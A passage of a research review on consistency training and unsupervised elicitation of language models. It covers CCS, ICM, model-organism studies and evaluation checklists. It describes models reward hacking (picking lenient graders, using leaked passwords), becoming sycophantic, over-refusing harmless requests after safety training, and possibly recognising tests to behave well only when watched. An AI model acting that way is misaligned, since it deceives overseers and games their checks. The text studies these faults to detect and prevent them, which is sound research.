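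Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of direct answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% on the same model with these misleading examples and 82.1% without them. The activations evidently still carried information about the right answer when the outputs had become less reliable.

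Like the earlier penalty, however, the loss is equally low for the truth and its exact opposite. Burns and colleagues therefore tried both readings of the probe and reported the better one, which requires labels. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) removed the need for labels by using conjunctions. Joining a statement from each of the probe's two groups with "and" always gives a false statement, so whichever group the result falls in must be the false one. They also examined why CCS did poorly on autoregressive models, the type behind today's chatbots. Burns and colleagues had tested one such model, GPT-J, on which CCS scored 61.7%.

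### Why other features pass the same test

The case for CCS assumed that few features other than truth have this structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has it. Take any such feature, for example whether the question mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if a question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first part of the loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the probe's output depends only on whether the question mentions an animal.

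A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers and has the same loss. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe could give such answers. Truth might still be the easiest feature to find, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which feature CCS finds in practice.

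They began with film reviews that the probe was meant to sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly, and only their random starting values determined which ones did.

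A more realistic version added a character called Alice, whose opinion of each review was randomly positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The prompt was rather leading, since it included the claim that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, and with an instruction-tuned model the effect was as clear only after several emphatic repetitions. But in another experiment the prompt described only Alice's general attitude to companies, without giving her answer to any question, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view on texts about companies.

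The consistency loss may have contributed little to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with noticing that principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that has no such loss, was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, so this result supports the view that CCS finds whatever difference is most prominent, which on clean datasets often corresponds to the right answer.

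Since CCS leaves the model unchanged, these experiments don't show what happens when a consistency term trains the model itself. The theorem still applies, because it concerns the loss. A model trained only to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation could do so by answering as Alice would.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Burns continued to pursue the general approach. He had argued in a forum post on the place of CCS in alignment research that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones, and he later joined a larger project, led by Wen, that responds directly to the critique. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) accept that many prominent features satisfy simple logical rules, and they also require the labels on different questions to predict one another.

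Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, and yᵢ is its label, "true" or "false". P is the probability that a pretrained model gives to the label when its prompt contains all the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when the labels all seem to follow one idea that the model can infer. The weight α sets how much the sum counts relative to contradictions, such as calling two solutions with different final answers both true.

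Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it chooses an example, gives it the most likely label, repairs any contradictions this causes and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so the search doesn't get stuck. Developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels with an ordinary pointwise loss.

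The contradiction count mainly prevents a degenerate solution in which every label is "true", which makes each label easy to predict from the others. Without the count, this solution appeared almost every time on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful of two replies, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The results were so strong that Wen and colleagues first suspected they had trained on the real labels by accident. ICM matched training on correct labels on TruthfulQA and GSM8K and beat training on crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca. It was 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. They also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. This model got 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels, and an assistant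 trained with it won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model. Both assistants were well behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because agreement among the model's answers can't reveal a preference that the model has no reason to associate with good poetry.

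In another check, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and found that the model learned more from ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's mistakes also fit that understanding, and they don't scatter in the way the argument from agreement requires.

### Simpler methods and collapse

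*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tested which parts of ICM matter. They measured how much each method closed the performance gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and one with many correctly labelled examples. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset, so much of the apparent gain came from showing the model what the task looked like.

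Bootstrapping, in which the model labels examples in batches and each batch's labels go into the prompt for the next, did better. When Shrivastava and colleagues also removed contradictions after each round, it closed 83–100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap for trained models. These simple methods leave out ICM's explicit search for labels that predict one another, though bootstrapping probably favours such labels anyway.

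The results didn't hold on larger datasets. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes over the data. In those runs the model kept making new labels as it trained, so its mistakes could affect later labels. Making all the labels before training prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest this is because longer training teaches a model new things, which its own labels can't supply.

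They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to locate it. On TruthfulQA, ICM's rule for contradictions used the correct labels. It required two false answers to get the same label, even if they contradicted each other. So if one answer is obviously false to the model, the rule supplies the right label for the other false answers. This weakens the claim that ICM used no labels there, although Wen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped only moderately without the rule.

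### Which set of answers is most coherent

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under a pretrained model. The model scores the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

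The negative of this number is the length in bits of the shortest description of the answers, so the most coherent set of answers is also the most compressible. Bootstrapping approximately samples from coherent sets, and ICM maximises a closely related quantity.

The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In Qiu and colleagues' example, people choose sauces for burgers and for chips. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent choice, with a probability of 30%, while no other pair has more than 17.5%. Considered separately, though, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips. Coherence can therefore correct an answer that looks likely in isolation, but it could also replace a right answer with a wrong one that fits the others better. An astrologer's answers to a hundred questions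 about personality, for example, would predict one another very well without being true.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that favour short descriptions, the best one measures length with the model closest to the process that produces the correct answers. They give a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases, which occur with probability δ, and assume that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. The bound subtracts √(2 log₂(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of labelled examples, so it guarantees nothing unless the description is much shorter than N/2 bits. That seems hard to achieve for answers to a large and varied set of questions. The theory is more useful for showing that success depends on how well the pretrained model represents the truth on the topic.

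An experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives the argument from coherence some direct support. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, convincing but incorrect ones. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters rated the deceptive solutions as more likely when it scored them one at a time. But when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. They explain that a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with related solutions. They also caution that GPT-5 was instructed to deceive, and that a model trained to deceive might not produce the same difference.

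In another experiment, repeated resampling raised a small Llama model's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking the best of 40 noisy rounds would overstate peak accuracy even if accuracy never fell afterwards. Early versions sometimes collapsed into narrow sets of coherent but poor answers. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers using the original context, an approach they compare to a KL penalty.

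### When something is more prominent than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the critique of CCS also applies to the newer methods. They evaluated CCS, PCA, probes trained on easier tasks with labels, and bootstrapping, which they used in place of ICM because it takes much less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy. None of the methods was reliable.

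The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2. As Farquhar and colleagues' account would predict, accuracy fell most with the character's agreement, the feature that a language model is most likely to treat as important.

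Results were worse on political statements. Each statement had one label for whether it was true and another for its political leaning, and the two were unrelated. Even when the prompt was about truth, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. Labels based on political leaning can be perfectly consistent and easy to predict from one another, so neither of ICM's requirements would rule them out. This test used Llama 3.1 8B without chain of thought, and a stronger model might do better.

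Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. In a test on spotting malicious computer commands, the researchers made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe, as they might be in real monitoring. Only a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers separated safe from malicious commands well, and only with the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama. Adding labels from an easy task to the CCS loss, or combining many probes, helped in some tests but not reliably.

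Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct labels. They give the example of a developer who uses such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. That developer would have no labels to check against, and might discover that the method had found the wrong feature only after the method failed badly.

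## When training for agreement strengthens misbehaviour

A consistency term that takes its targets from the model can reinforce misbehaviour as well as wrong answers. Africa and Mani, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested when this happens. They trained models to misbehave (such models are known as model organisms) and compared how often they did so before and after consistency training.

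### The faults and the methods

The study used 108 model organisms, built from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. The test has 24 tasks, many of which offer a chance to cheat, for example by choosing the most lenient grader or using a leaked password.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice. The test asks 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
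- Sycophancy came from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The test checks whether the model also confirms wrong answers.
- Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant clue. The models learned from restaurant reviews that were positive whenever they mentioned "ambiance", and the test reverses that pattern.

In five of the seven methods, the faulty model trains on pseudo-labels it writes for new prompts. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average log-probability per token. Diverse decoding generates three answers with different sampling procedures and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning. In self-refinement, the model revises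 its own draft, and in self-rewarding, it grades its answer from 0 to 5 and adds the grade to the label. The other two methods, BCT and ACT, train the model to treat a cued prompt like the clean one.

### Results for each fault

The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points. The averages exclude the 70-billion-parameter models, except in the last row.

| | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
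|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before consistency training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 77.6% | 40.3% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 | −2.7 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 | +9.5 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
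| Runs in which the fault fell | 63% | 72% | 25% | 50% |

(The paper counts 602 runs, including 80 with ACT or BCT. Its tables list 160 runs for those two methods, which would make the total 682.)

Reward hacking and sycophancy started at nearly the same rate, so both had about the same room to change, but they mostly moved in opposite directions. ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs and BCT in 19. Each method also reduced emergent misalignment in 19 of 20 runs, removing nearly all of it on average. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT. With BCT it fell in 7 of 20, which is not significantly different from half, so the average rise of 10.0 points is weak evidence that BCT makes sycophancy worse.

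The changes varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which a fault became less frequent. This measure counts a run that leaves the fault's rate unchanged the same as one that raises it, and a model that already confirms every wrong answer can't get worse. The significance tests also treat the runs as independent, although most runs differ from four others only in their random seed.

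The large falls in reward hacking may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to cheat at it. In one table, MMLU scores average 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. But a second table, which sorts the other methods' runs by model, implies that they averaged only about 33%, so it is hard to say how much of the damage ACT and BCT caused. Such damage is less likely to explain the emergent misalignment result, because that test discards incoherent answers.

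Removing a fault did not make the models safer in general. On StrongREJECT, which measures how far a model helps with forbidden requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in the appendix treats this as an improvement, but a higher score means more help with harmful requests.)

### When picking the highest-scoring answer does harm

Some consistency methods sample several answers and keep the highest-scoring one as the training label. Africa and Mani prove a result about when this makes the labels worse. If the probability that an answer is bad never falls as its score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be bad as a random one, and taking more samples never reduces that risk. If the probability never rises with the score, the selected answer is no more likely to be bad than a random one, and taking more samples never increases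 the risk.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are bad and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the method keeps a bad answer unless all three are good, so the probability of a bad answer is 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. If bad answers always score lower, the method keeps a bad answer only when all three are bad, which has probability 0.4³ = 6.4%.

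The proof uses the fact that the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. Selection therefore favours high-scoring answers, and the slope of the curve determines how much this changes the share of bad labels. Suppose 45% of the answers in the top half of the scores are bad, and 35% of those in the bottom half. The best of three answers comes from the top half 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, so the share of bad labels rises from 40% to 0.875 × 45% + 0.125 × 35% = 43.75%. With unlimited samples it would reach only 45%.

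The proposition is about the labels, and a model trained on them may misbehave at a different rate. It also doesn't apply to BCT and ACT, which don't select among answers.

### Why selection was probably not the main cause

When Africa and Mani measured the curves, most were nearly flat, with the share of bad answers varying by less than 10 points across the range of scores. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%. As the calculation above shows, selection on such a gentle slope can't change the labels much. (The paper presents reward hacking in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as an exception that predicts amplification. But that model's high-scoring answers were bad less often, which by the proposition predicts suppression, and its reward hacking did fall.)

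Taking more samples didn't strengthen the effect either. In a test on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, self-confidence reduced reward hacking by 17.1 points with one sample, which leaves nothing to select between, and by 9.8 points with sixteen. Self-rewarding reduced it by 22.0 points with one sample and 7.3 with sixteen. Diverse decoding reduced it by 14.6 points with one sample but raised it by 9.8 points with two.

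The most informative control is greedy self-training. The model writes roughly its most likely answer to each prompt, then trains on that answer without scoring, filtering or revision.

| Fault | Greedy self-training | Average of the five labelling methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.1 |

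Africa and Mani conclude that reward hacking and emergent misalignment fall mainly because the model trains on its own outputs. They call the mechanism distributional shift, meaning that the labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally write, whichever candidate the method picks. They define this shift as a KL divergence but report no values for it, so their argument depends largely on ruling out the choice of candidate as the cause.

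It is also not obvious why training a model on its own outputs should change it. Ordinary samples already follow the model's distribution, so training on them should not change the model on average. The effect must come from details such as the less random sampling, the revisions and added grades, or noise from training on a small set of labels.

The source of the labels did seem to matter. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the labels with ones from the stronger 70-billion-parameter Llama, the reduction in reward hacking shrank from 24.9 points to 2.4. With labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it grew from 19.5 points to 39.0. I would be wrong to lean on these numbers, however, 

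because the two starting figures should be equal (neither run replaced any labels) and a fall of 39 points is impossible from the stated starting rate of 22.78%.

Greedy self-training also does not explain the largest effects. In matched comparisons, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the greedy self-training control did, and BCT reduced it by 34.4 points more.

For sycophancy, Africa and Mani instead attribute the rise to scoring and selection, because greedy self-training left the average almost unchanged. The results for individual methods fit this explanation poorly. Among the labelling methods, self-refinement and self-rewarding caused the largest rises, yet neither chooses between candidates in its standard form. Sycophancy fell slightly with diverse decoding, which does choose between candidates. In the matched comparisons, only multi-view consistency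 was significantly worse than the control. When an outside reward model chose the labels, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average rise was just 1.5 points.

### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani attribute the contrast between the faults to how stable each one is. Consistency training reinforces misbehaviour that stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes, because the model's outputs agree on it. When the misbehaviour takes a different form each time, there is little agreement to reinforce.

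To test this, they gave two instruction-tuned Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the same prompts and compared the labels they produced. The KL divergence between the two models' labels was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

The idea is plausible, but this is a weak test of it. The test compares two models, while the idea is about how one model behaves as its prompts or sampling change. The reward-hacking tasks are also much more varied than problems about common divisors, so even honest answers to them would probably differ more. Spurious correlation looks like a counterexample to the idea. A model that applies one simple rule to every review has a very stable fault, yet the fault decreased in half of the runs and increased or stayed the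 same in the other half.

The largest models are also hard to fit into the account. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently. That may be true, but their emergent misalignment would then have to remain brittle, and the study doesn't separately measure coherence or brittleness. Ten runs per fault, from two models and one random seed, are also too few to settle the question. A better test would measure how stable a fault is before consistency training and use that to predict the result.

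In the emergent misalignment test, GPT-4o rated answers from 0 to 100, and those below 30 normally count as misaligned. Misalignment fell by 6.7 points with a cutoff of 40, but by only 1.6 with a cutoff of 20. Africa and Mani infer that training removes borderline answers and leaves deeply entrenched misbehaviour mostly intact. But the fall at the lower cutoff would also be small if few answers scored below 20 to begin with. Because these ratings and many of the study's other measurements come from a language model, errors by the judge could affect the results.

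### Why the same methods reduced sycophancy elsewhere

In earlier studies, BCT and ACT usually made models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the clean answers. They say the ordinary models that Irpan and colleagues trained usually gave clean answers that were not sycophantic, whereas the model organisms were already so sycophantic that even their clean answers often showed it.

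BCT can remove a deliberately induced fault when the model's clean answers are free of it. Gautam and colleagues trained three models on harmful examples under a system prompt that asked for the bad behaviour. The models then misbehaved when given that prompt but rarely without it. After BCT trained them to answer with the prompt as they did without it, misbehaviour fell to near zero in all three.

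It is less clear that this explains the rise in sycophancy. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no answer from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. The models may have learned to confirm and praise regardless of the prompt, but the only way to tell is to read their answers to clean prompts.

The starting model also matters. Averaged over the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction tuning, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects strongly against the increase. The earlier studies used instruction-tuned models, which could explain part of the difference in results, although the comparison did not include BCT or ACT.

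These figures also suggest that one model accounts for nearly all of the average rise. The 4.1-point average for the labelling methods covers five models in roughly equal numbers, so base Llama's 19.8-point rise contributes about 4.0 points (19.8/5). The other four models must have averaged a rise of only about 0.2 points. Two of them, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, also appear to be base models, so a lack of instruction tuning can't fully explain base Llama's rise.

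The study therefore gives little reason to expect the labelling methods to make an ordinary chatbot much more sycophantic. The risk is greater for developers who apply consistency training before instruction tuning, or to a model that is already strongly sycophantic. Africa and Mani advise these developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for misbehaviour again afterwards. It is also uncertain how closely faults induced with a small, uniform dataset resemble those that arise in normal training.

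### Whether consistency could make a model more strategic

Africa and Mani did not test deception or scheming, in which a model hides its aims while pursuing them. They expect scheming to be a coherent fault, so on their account consistency training could strengthen it.

Pres and colleagues discuss a related objection in their position paper. A model under strong pressure to be consistent across many situations could learn a separate rule for each one, but learning a single representation of what it is, how it tends to act and how people treat it would be more efficient. This self-model could let it apply general knowledge about how developers train and test AI systems to its own situation. It might then recognise a test, plan further ahead and behave well only while someone is checking.

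They reply that a model which is consistent and describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee. Auditors now have to search for deception with large numbers of adversarial prompts, whereas a model trained to explain its behaviour faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. They cite one misaligned model that did report its own misalignment. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as consistency checks cover more situations, because the model's actions and explanations have to agree in all of them.

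This reply is convincing only if the checks include situations in which the model would misbehave. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a check, and describes itself as well behaved, satisfies every consistency term computed from those checks. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty, and still recommend separate tests for deception and for whether a model can detect that it is being tested. Neither the objection nor the reply has direct experimental support. An experiment would need a model organism whose fault doesn't appear during checks, and auditors who try to find the fault before and after consistency training.

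## Testing whether accuracy rose with agreement

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with a consistency term and tests it on 1,000 questions, each in two wordings. The developer knows the right answers and can therefore sort each pair of replies into one of four groups.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | 640 |
| Same wrong answer | 100 | 310 |
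| One right, one wrong | 300 | 40 |
| Two different wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
| **Agreement** | 65% | 95% |
| **Accuracy over all 2,000 answers** | 70% | 66% |
| **Share of agreeing pairs that are wrong** | 15% | 33% |

The agreement rate is the sum of the first two rows, so it counts a shared mistake as a success. It rose by 30 points, but of the 300 extra pairs that agree, 90 agree on the right answer and 210 on a wrong one. A developer who looked only at this rate would approve the new model, although it makes more mistakes than the old one.

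Counting only the pairs with two right answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because that number rose from 550 to 640. But the number of questions with at least one right answer fell from 850 to 680.

Testing a single wording can also mislead. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates accuracy on the original wording from average accuracy across paraphrases. Suppose that, of the 300 split pairs before training, 100 were right in the original wording and 200 in the other. Accuracy on the original wording was (550 + 100)/1,000 = 65% before training and, if the 40 split pairs after training divide evenly, is 66% afterwards. A benchmark that uses only the original wording would show a small gain.

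Real models also differ in how often their stable answers are right. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compares models on 30 items from legal documents under repeated conditions. Astra gave the same label throughout on 28 items and was wrong on six of them. Sonnet did so on 25 and was wrong on one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent across paraphrases (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what happens to one model when training rewards agreement directly.

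### The order of the tests

The first two tests can reject a run cheaply, so it makes sense to start with them.

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy on labelled questions | The model agrees with itself on wrong answers |
| 2. Pairs whose answers ought to differ | Rigidity, where the model gives the same answer to different questions |
| 3. Relations and cues never trained on | The model has learned only the training pattern |
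| 4. Mentions of a cue where it changed the answer | Obfuscation |
| 5. A judge not used in training | The model has learned what one judge likes |
| 6. General capabilities and refusals | Lost abilities or blanket caution |
| 7. Known faults, measured again | Training has strengthened existing misbehaviour |

### Labelled questions and contrasting pairs

The labelled questions need a balanced mix of answers. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that reads medical images, to give the same answer to paraphrased questions. With the consistency term alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. It would have scored 90% on a test where 90% of the right answers were "yes".

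The test also has to be large enough to detect a fall in accuracy. When Sadanandan and Behzadan added a loss for correct answers, the share of questions where rewording flipped the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%. They call accuracy stable because the change isn't statistically significant. But with 158 questions the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true fall could be as large as 10 points. In the invented example the margin is just under 4 points, barely small enough to detect the 4-point fall. Comparing the same questions before and after training usually narrows the margin.

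In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to revise GPT-5.1's probability forecasts so that they were more accurate and contradicted each other less. Training used no outcomes for the negated questions, but the researchers could still score those forecasts, because an event's outcome also determines the outcome of its negation. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, improved by 20% on the negated questions and 9% on the originals. The negated forecasts started out worse than the originals and ended almost as good, which suggests that what the model learned from the labelled questions carried over to the negated ones.

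Paraphrases can't detect rigidity, because a model should give the same answer to a paraphrase. The second test therefore needs small edits that change the correct answer. If an X-ray shows fluid only in the left lung, the developer can ask about the left lung and then the right, and count the pair as correct only if both answers are correct. A model that always says "Yes" gets every such pair wrong. For a model trained to ignore users' hints, the test should include correct hints, since Gupta and colleagues found that these lose influence too.

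Someone should also read the test pairs. For *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, one author read 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. If a third of the paraphrases ask for something else, 95% agreement is a bad sign. Yuan and colleagues found no errors in 150 approved groups of forecasting questions, 50 for each of three relations, but a clean sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, because (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Rejected paraphrases can each become a contrasting pair once someone labels them.

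### New relations and unmentioned cues

A developer who trained on paraphrases should test negation, implication and translation, and report each separately. Chua and colleagues' training reduced the influence of several new cues but didn't make answers to paraphrases more consistent, and an average would hide that kind of difference. The developer should also test on new data. Sadanandan and Behzadan's training cut answer flips by 70% on X-rays from the collection used in training, but by only 43% on a Spanish collection.

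It is best to count the answers that switch toward a cue's suggested option separately from those that switch away from it. Imran and colleagues point out that if a cue moves half of a model's answers toward that option and half away, the overall rate of choosing it stays the same even though every answer changes.

The fourth test counts how often the model mentions a cue, using only questions where adding the cue switched the model's answer to the suggested option. On other questions, the cue may not have influenced the answer. Some switches happen by chance, which complicated the results of Imran and colleagues, but a developer can estimate how many and subtract them.

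Suppose a model picks the suggested option 10% of the time without the cue and 20% with it. If the two answers are independent, the model switches to that option on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of questions. Running the prompt twice without the cue would produce the same kind of switch on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of questions, so half of the switches are due to chance. If the model mentions the cue in 60% of the switches the cue caused and in none of the others, the measured rate of mentions is 30%. Now suppose training weakens the cue's effect, so that the model picks the option 12% of the time with the cue. Switches fall to 10.8% of questions, of which 9 points are still due to chance. The measured rate falls to 10%, even though the model still mentions the cue in 60% of the switches the cue caused. A developer can correct for this by running the prompt twice without the cue, subtracting the resulting 9% from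 the switches, and dividing the mentions by the remaining switches, which gives 60% both before and after training.

Imran and colleagues counted as a mention any text that would make no sense without the cue. They warn that this probably overstates what a monitor would notice without knowing which cue to look for. A second reader who doesn't know the cue would give a more realistic figure.

### A different judge

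A judge's approval after training is weak evidence if that approval was also the reward. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* describes a better arrangement, in which the reward came from text similarity and a separate 70-billion-parameter Llama then judged whether the 8-billion-parameter model's answers carried the same information. Using a judge from another developer, or having people read a sample, would be better still, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

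Vague answers are the main thing to look for. "It depends on the patient" contradicts almost nothing, so a judge that checks only for conflict will count it as agreement. In the invented example, suppose the model learned to answer vaguely on 200 of the 350 pairs that used to disagree. Agreement measured by this judge would rise from 65% to 85% only because those answers had become vague.

To test whether the judge mistakes vague replies and refusals for agreement, a developer can mix some in with the real pairs and count how many the judge passes. It also helps to have the judge read each reply alone and write down the answer that reply gives. A reply with no answer shouldn't count as agreeing with anything. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) uses a similar rule for multiple-choice questions, where a reply without a readable answer lowers the consistency score.

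### General abilities, refusals and known faults

A model can do very well on the trained behaviour because it can no longer do much else. BCT, for example, made gpt-oss-20b resist every jailbreak but ruined its mathematics. Han and colleagues checked for such damage with tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, but they acknowledge that these leave out programming, long documents and the quality of conversation. A developer should therefore also test whatever else the model is meant to do.

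Tests of refusal need to include harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. After Han and colleagues trained models to volunteer safety warnings, Llama-3.1-8B's score on harmless requests fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1. They attribute the drop to excessive refusals on a few topics, which a test of unrelated everyday requests would probably have missed.

The last test is to repeat, after training, the measurements of misbehaviour that the developer made beforehand. Africa and Mani recommend adversarial testing at this point, especially when the size of the model changes. In their study, the same method reduced some faults and strengthened others, so each fault needs to be measured separately.

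### Control runs

Comparing a model before and after training doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency term, because fine-tuning alone can change a model's style, confidence and accuracy. A control run repeats the training without that term.

In Imran and colleagues' control, both prompts in each pair are copies of the clean one and everything else stays the same, so the model never learns to treat a cued prompt like a clean one. If such a control, run for the invented example, raised agreement from 65% to 75% and lowered accuracy from 70% to 69%, fine-tuning alone would account for 10 of the 30 points of agreement gained and one of the four points of accuracy lost. The consistency term would account for the rest.

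Methods that select among the model's own answers, for example by majority vote, need a control that trains on unselected answers. If the control does equally well, the selection wasn't responsible for the improvement. Africa and Mani's greedy self-training is such a control, but taking the model's most likely answer is itself a form of selection. Training on one random sample per prompt would be a cleaner control.

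A third option is to keep the paired prompts and set the weight to zero. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. The full method trained the model on geometry problems in original and rotated form, and gave a bonus when both answers were right. It raised the average benchmark score by 2.55 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Using the rotated pictures without the bonus raised the score by 0.44 points, so the bonus accounts for most of the gain.

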